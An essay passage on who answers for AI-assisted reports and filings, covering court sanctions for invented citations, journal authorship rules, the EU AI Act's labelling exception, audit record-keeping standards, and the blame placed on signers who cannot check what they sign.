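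Deloitte's assurance is harder to accept for the Canadian report, whose cost-effectiveness analyses drew on nonexistent papers. To test that assurance, an auditor would have to list the claims that rested on each invented paper and trace them to the recommendations. Neither Deloitte nor its clients appear to have published such an analysis.

### What courts expect of a signature

Courts have the clearest rules about what a signature means. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies that, as far as the lawyer knows, its legal arguments are warranted and its factual claims have support or probably will have it. That knowledge must come from "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so a lawyer who signs without checking has broken the rule even if every claim turns out to be true.

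The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a filing that cited six nonexistent cases. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without reading the cases, because he trusted Schwartz. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases. The judge did not accept trust in ChatGPT or in a colleague as an excuse, and ordered the two men and their firm to pay $5,000.

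In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama examined each lawyer's part more closely. One lawyer had added citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's draft motions, and neither the colleague nor their team leader had checked them. The judge publicly reprimanded all three and removed them from the case, but did not punish the firm or two other lawyers on the team. She considered fines too weak a deterrent, since lawyers had continued to file invented cases despite two years of penalties and bad publicity. Sign-off made it easy to identify who was responsible, but it had not made the lawyers check the citations.

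Some courts have added a duty of disclosure. Under a notice updated in May 2024, the Federal Court of Canada requires parties to declare AI-generated content at the start of a document and allows them to identify which paragraphs contain it. Identifying the paragraphs is more useful to an auditor than a notice about the whole document. But parties don't have to declare anything if AI only suggested changes that a person then considered and made by hand. The rule therefore applies to who wrote the text and largely leaves out where its claims came from.

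Unlike most readers of reports, courts also have opposing lawyers, who have every reason to look up each case and the training to notice when someone has exaggerated what a real case decided.

### Authors who cannot answer for their work

Scientific journals treat accountability as part of authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires every author to have contributed substantially, helped write or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for the work. It says chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

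The rule makes a person answerable for every paper, but it does not ensure that anyone checks the paper. According to Fortune (2026), GPTZero examined more than 4,000 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI research conference, and reported hundreds of invented citations in at least 53 of them. Each paper had human authors and at least three reviewers.

The rule also means that a list of authors can hide where the main idea came from. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (*Quanta Magazine*, November 2026) describes the open dispute this has led to in mathematics, where models now contribute important arguments. Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, while OpenAI signs papers as a company. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans.

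Anthropic's practice gives readers better information about who contributed the claims. The strongest objection to it is that Claude cannot retract a paper, lose its reputation or compensate anyone for an error. Claude can answer questions about a proof, and in mathematics a correct answer is useful whoever gives it. But if the model has misrepresented earlier work or proved something slightly different from the result stated in the paper, a person or a company still has to correct the record. OpenAI's practice identifies an organisation that could do this, but not which people or models had the ideas.

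This disagreement matters less in mathematics than in most fields, because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language. After that, readers don't have to rely on anyone's reputation to trust the proof, and the dispute is mainly about credit. No program can check in the same way whether reminders caused a fall in missed appointments.

An author's name stands for both credit and responsibility, which is part of the difficulty. Journals already separate the two when an author dies before publication. They usually keep the name, and the surviving authors answer for the work. *The BMJ*, a medical journal, goes further and asks for a guarantor, who accepts full responsibility for the work, had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. A paper could similarly credit a model with an argument and name a person as guarantor. Readers would learn more from this than if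 the paper left the model out or listed it as an ordinary author.

### Europe's labelling rule and its exception

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to label text that they generate or manipulate with AI and publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying a separate duty, which requires AI providers to mark their systems' output in machine-readable form. It did not propose delaying the duty to label published text.

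The law does not require a label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exception makes sense for a newspaper whose editors check every article thoroughly, because a label might only make readers distrust the text.

But the article does not specify how thorough the review must be. Deloitte's staff had reviewed the AI output in the Australian report, and the firm was responsible for the result. Under a rule like this, Deloitte could have argued that the original report needed no label. The exception also doesn't require anyone to save a draft or list what the reviewer checked, so an outsider who doubted the review would have little to examine.

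Like the Canadian court's notice, Article 50 concerns how text is produced. It would not apply to a public report if an analyst wrote every word but took the main conclusion from a model.

### Professions that already keep records

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has one of the most specific rules on retention. Its standard AS 1215 requires that an experienced auditor with no connection to the work be able to understand from the audit file what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also identify who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when.

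Several of the standard's other requirements would suit jointly written reports:

- The file must include important information that contradicts the final conclusion.
- After the file closes, nobody may delete anything from it, and anyone who adds to it must record their name, the date and the reason.
- The firm has to keep the file for seven years.
- A spoken explanation is not enough to prove that someone did work missing from the file.

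Under these rules, a clinic would have to record that its new booking system started in the same month as the reminders. The rule on spoken explanations would also mean that an auditor did not have to rely on the analyst's memory. But the standard does not require a record of every edit, so an auditor might not find out that a model had changed "was associated with" to "reduced".

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC must follow AS 1215 when they audit companies listed in the United States, so they know how to keep the records it requires. The standard does not cover their consultancy reports, and cost is the likely obstacle to keeping similar records for those. A full audit file would be excessive for a short marketing report but easier to justify for a government review worth A$440,000.

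Intelligence Community Directive 203, a rule for American intelligence agencies, addresses changes in claims more directly. It requires analysts to distinguish the information they have from their own assumptions and judgements, and to explain how their main judgements agree with or differ from those in earlier published analysis. A reader would then learn why "may" had become "will" from one report to the next. The rule covers changes between published reports, but an organisation could extend it to drafts by requiring a sentence of explanation whenever a main conclusion becomes firmer during revision.

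### Blame without the means to check

In all these arrangements, the person who finally accepts responsibility may not have been able to check what they signed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a person takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

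Suppose a manager has four hours to review the 200-claim report from the worked audit. At ten minutes per claim, the manager can check 24 claims. If 10 of the 200 are wrong and the manager picks claims at random, he or she will find about one error on average and has a 27 per cent chance of finding none. A model can produce another report of the same length in minutes, but checking it takes just as long as checking the first. If an employer increases the number of reports without allowing more time for review, managers will check a smaller share of the claims in each report, and their signatures will be weaker evidence that the reports are correct.

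The obvious reply is that signing a report means accepting the duty to check it. A signer who cannot check a report can refuse to sign it, and it would be strange to excuse LoDuca because he had not read the cases. If people could escape blame by pointing to the model, they would have little reason to read its output carefully. This reply is convincing when the signer could have checked the report, as LoDuca could have by looking up six cases.

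The case for holding the signer responsible is less convincing when they lacked the necessary time, access or authority. The manager may have seen only the final version of the hospital paragraph, without the staffing figures that the analyst removed. An employee who would lose their job by refusing to sign has not freely accepted responsibility. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, blame depends on what a person could have expected, and the manager had little reason to suspect a missing caveat. The employer decided what the manager would see and how long the review would take, and so deserves much of the blame. *The BMJ*'s definition of a guarantor addresses this by combining responsibility with access to the data and control over publication.

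An organisation could also let people sign for only part of a report. Financial auditors do something similar when they issue a qualified opinion, which approves a company's accounts except for specified matters. The clinic's analyst could sign for the 18 per cent fall and state beside the signature that nobody had yet tested whether the reminders caused it.
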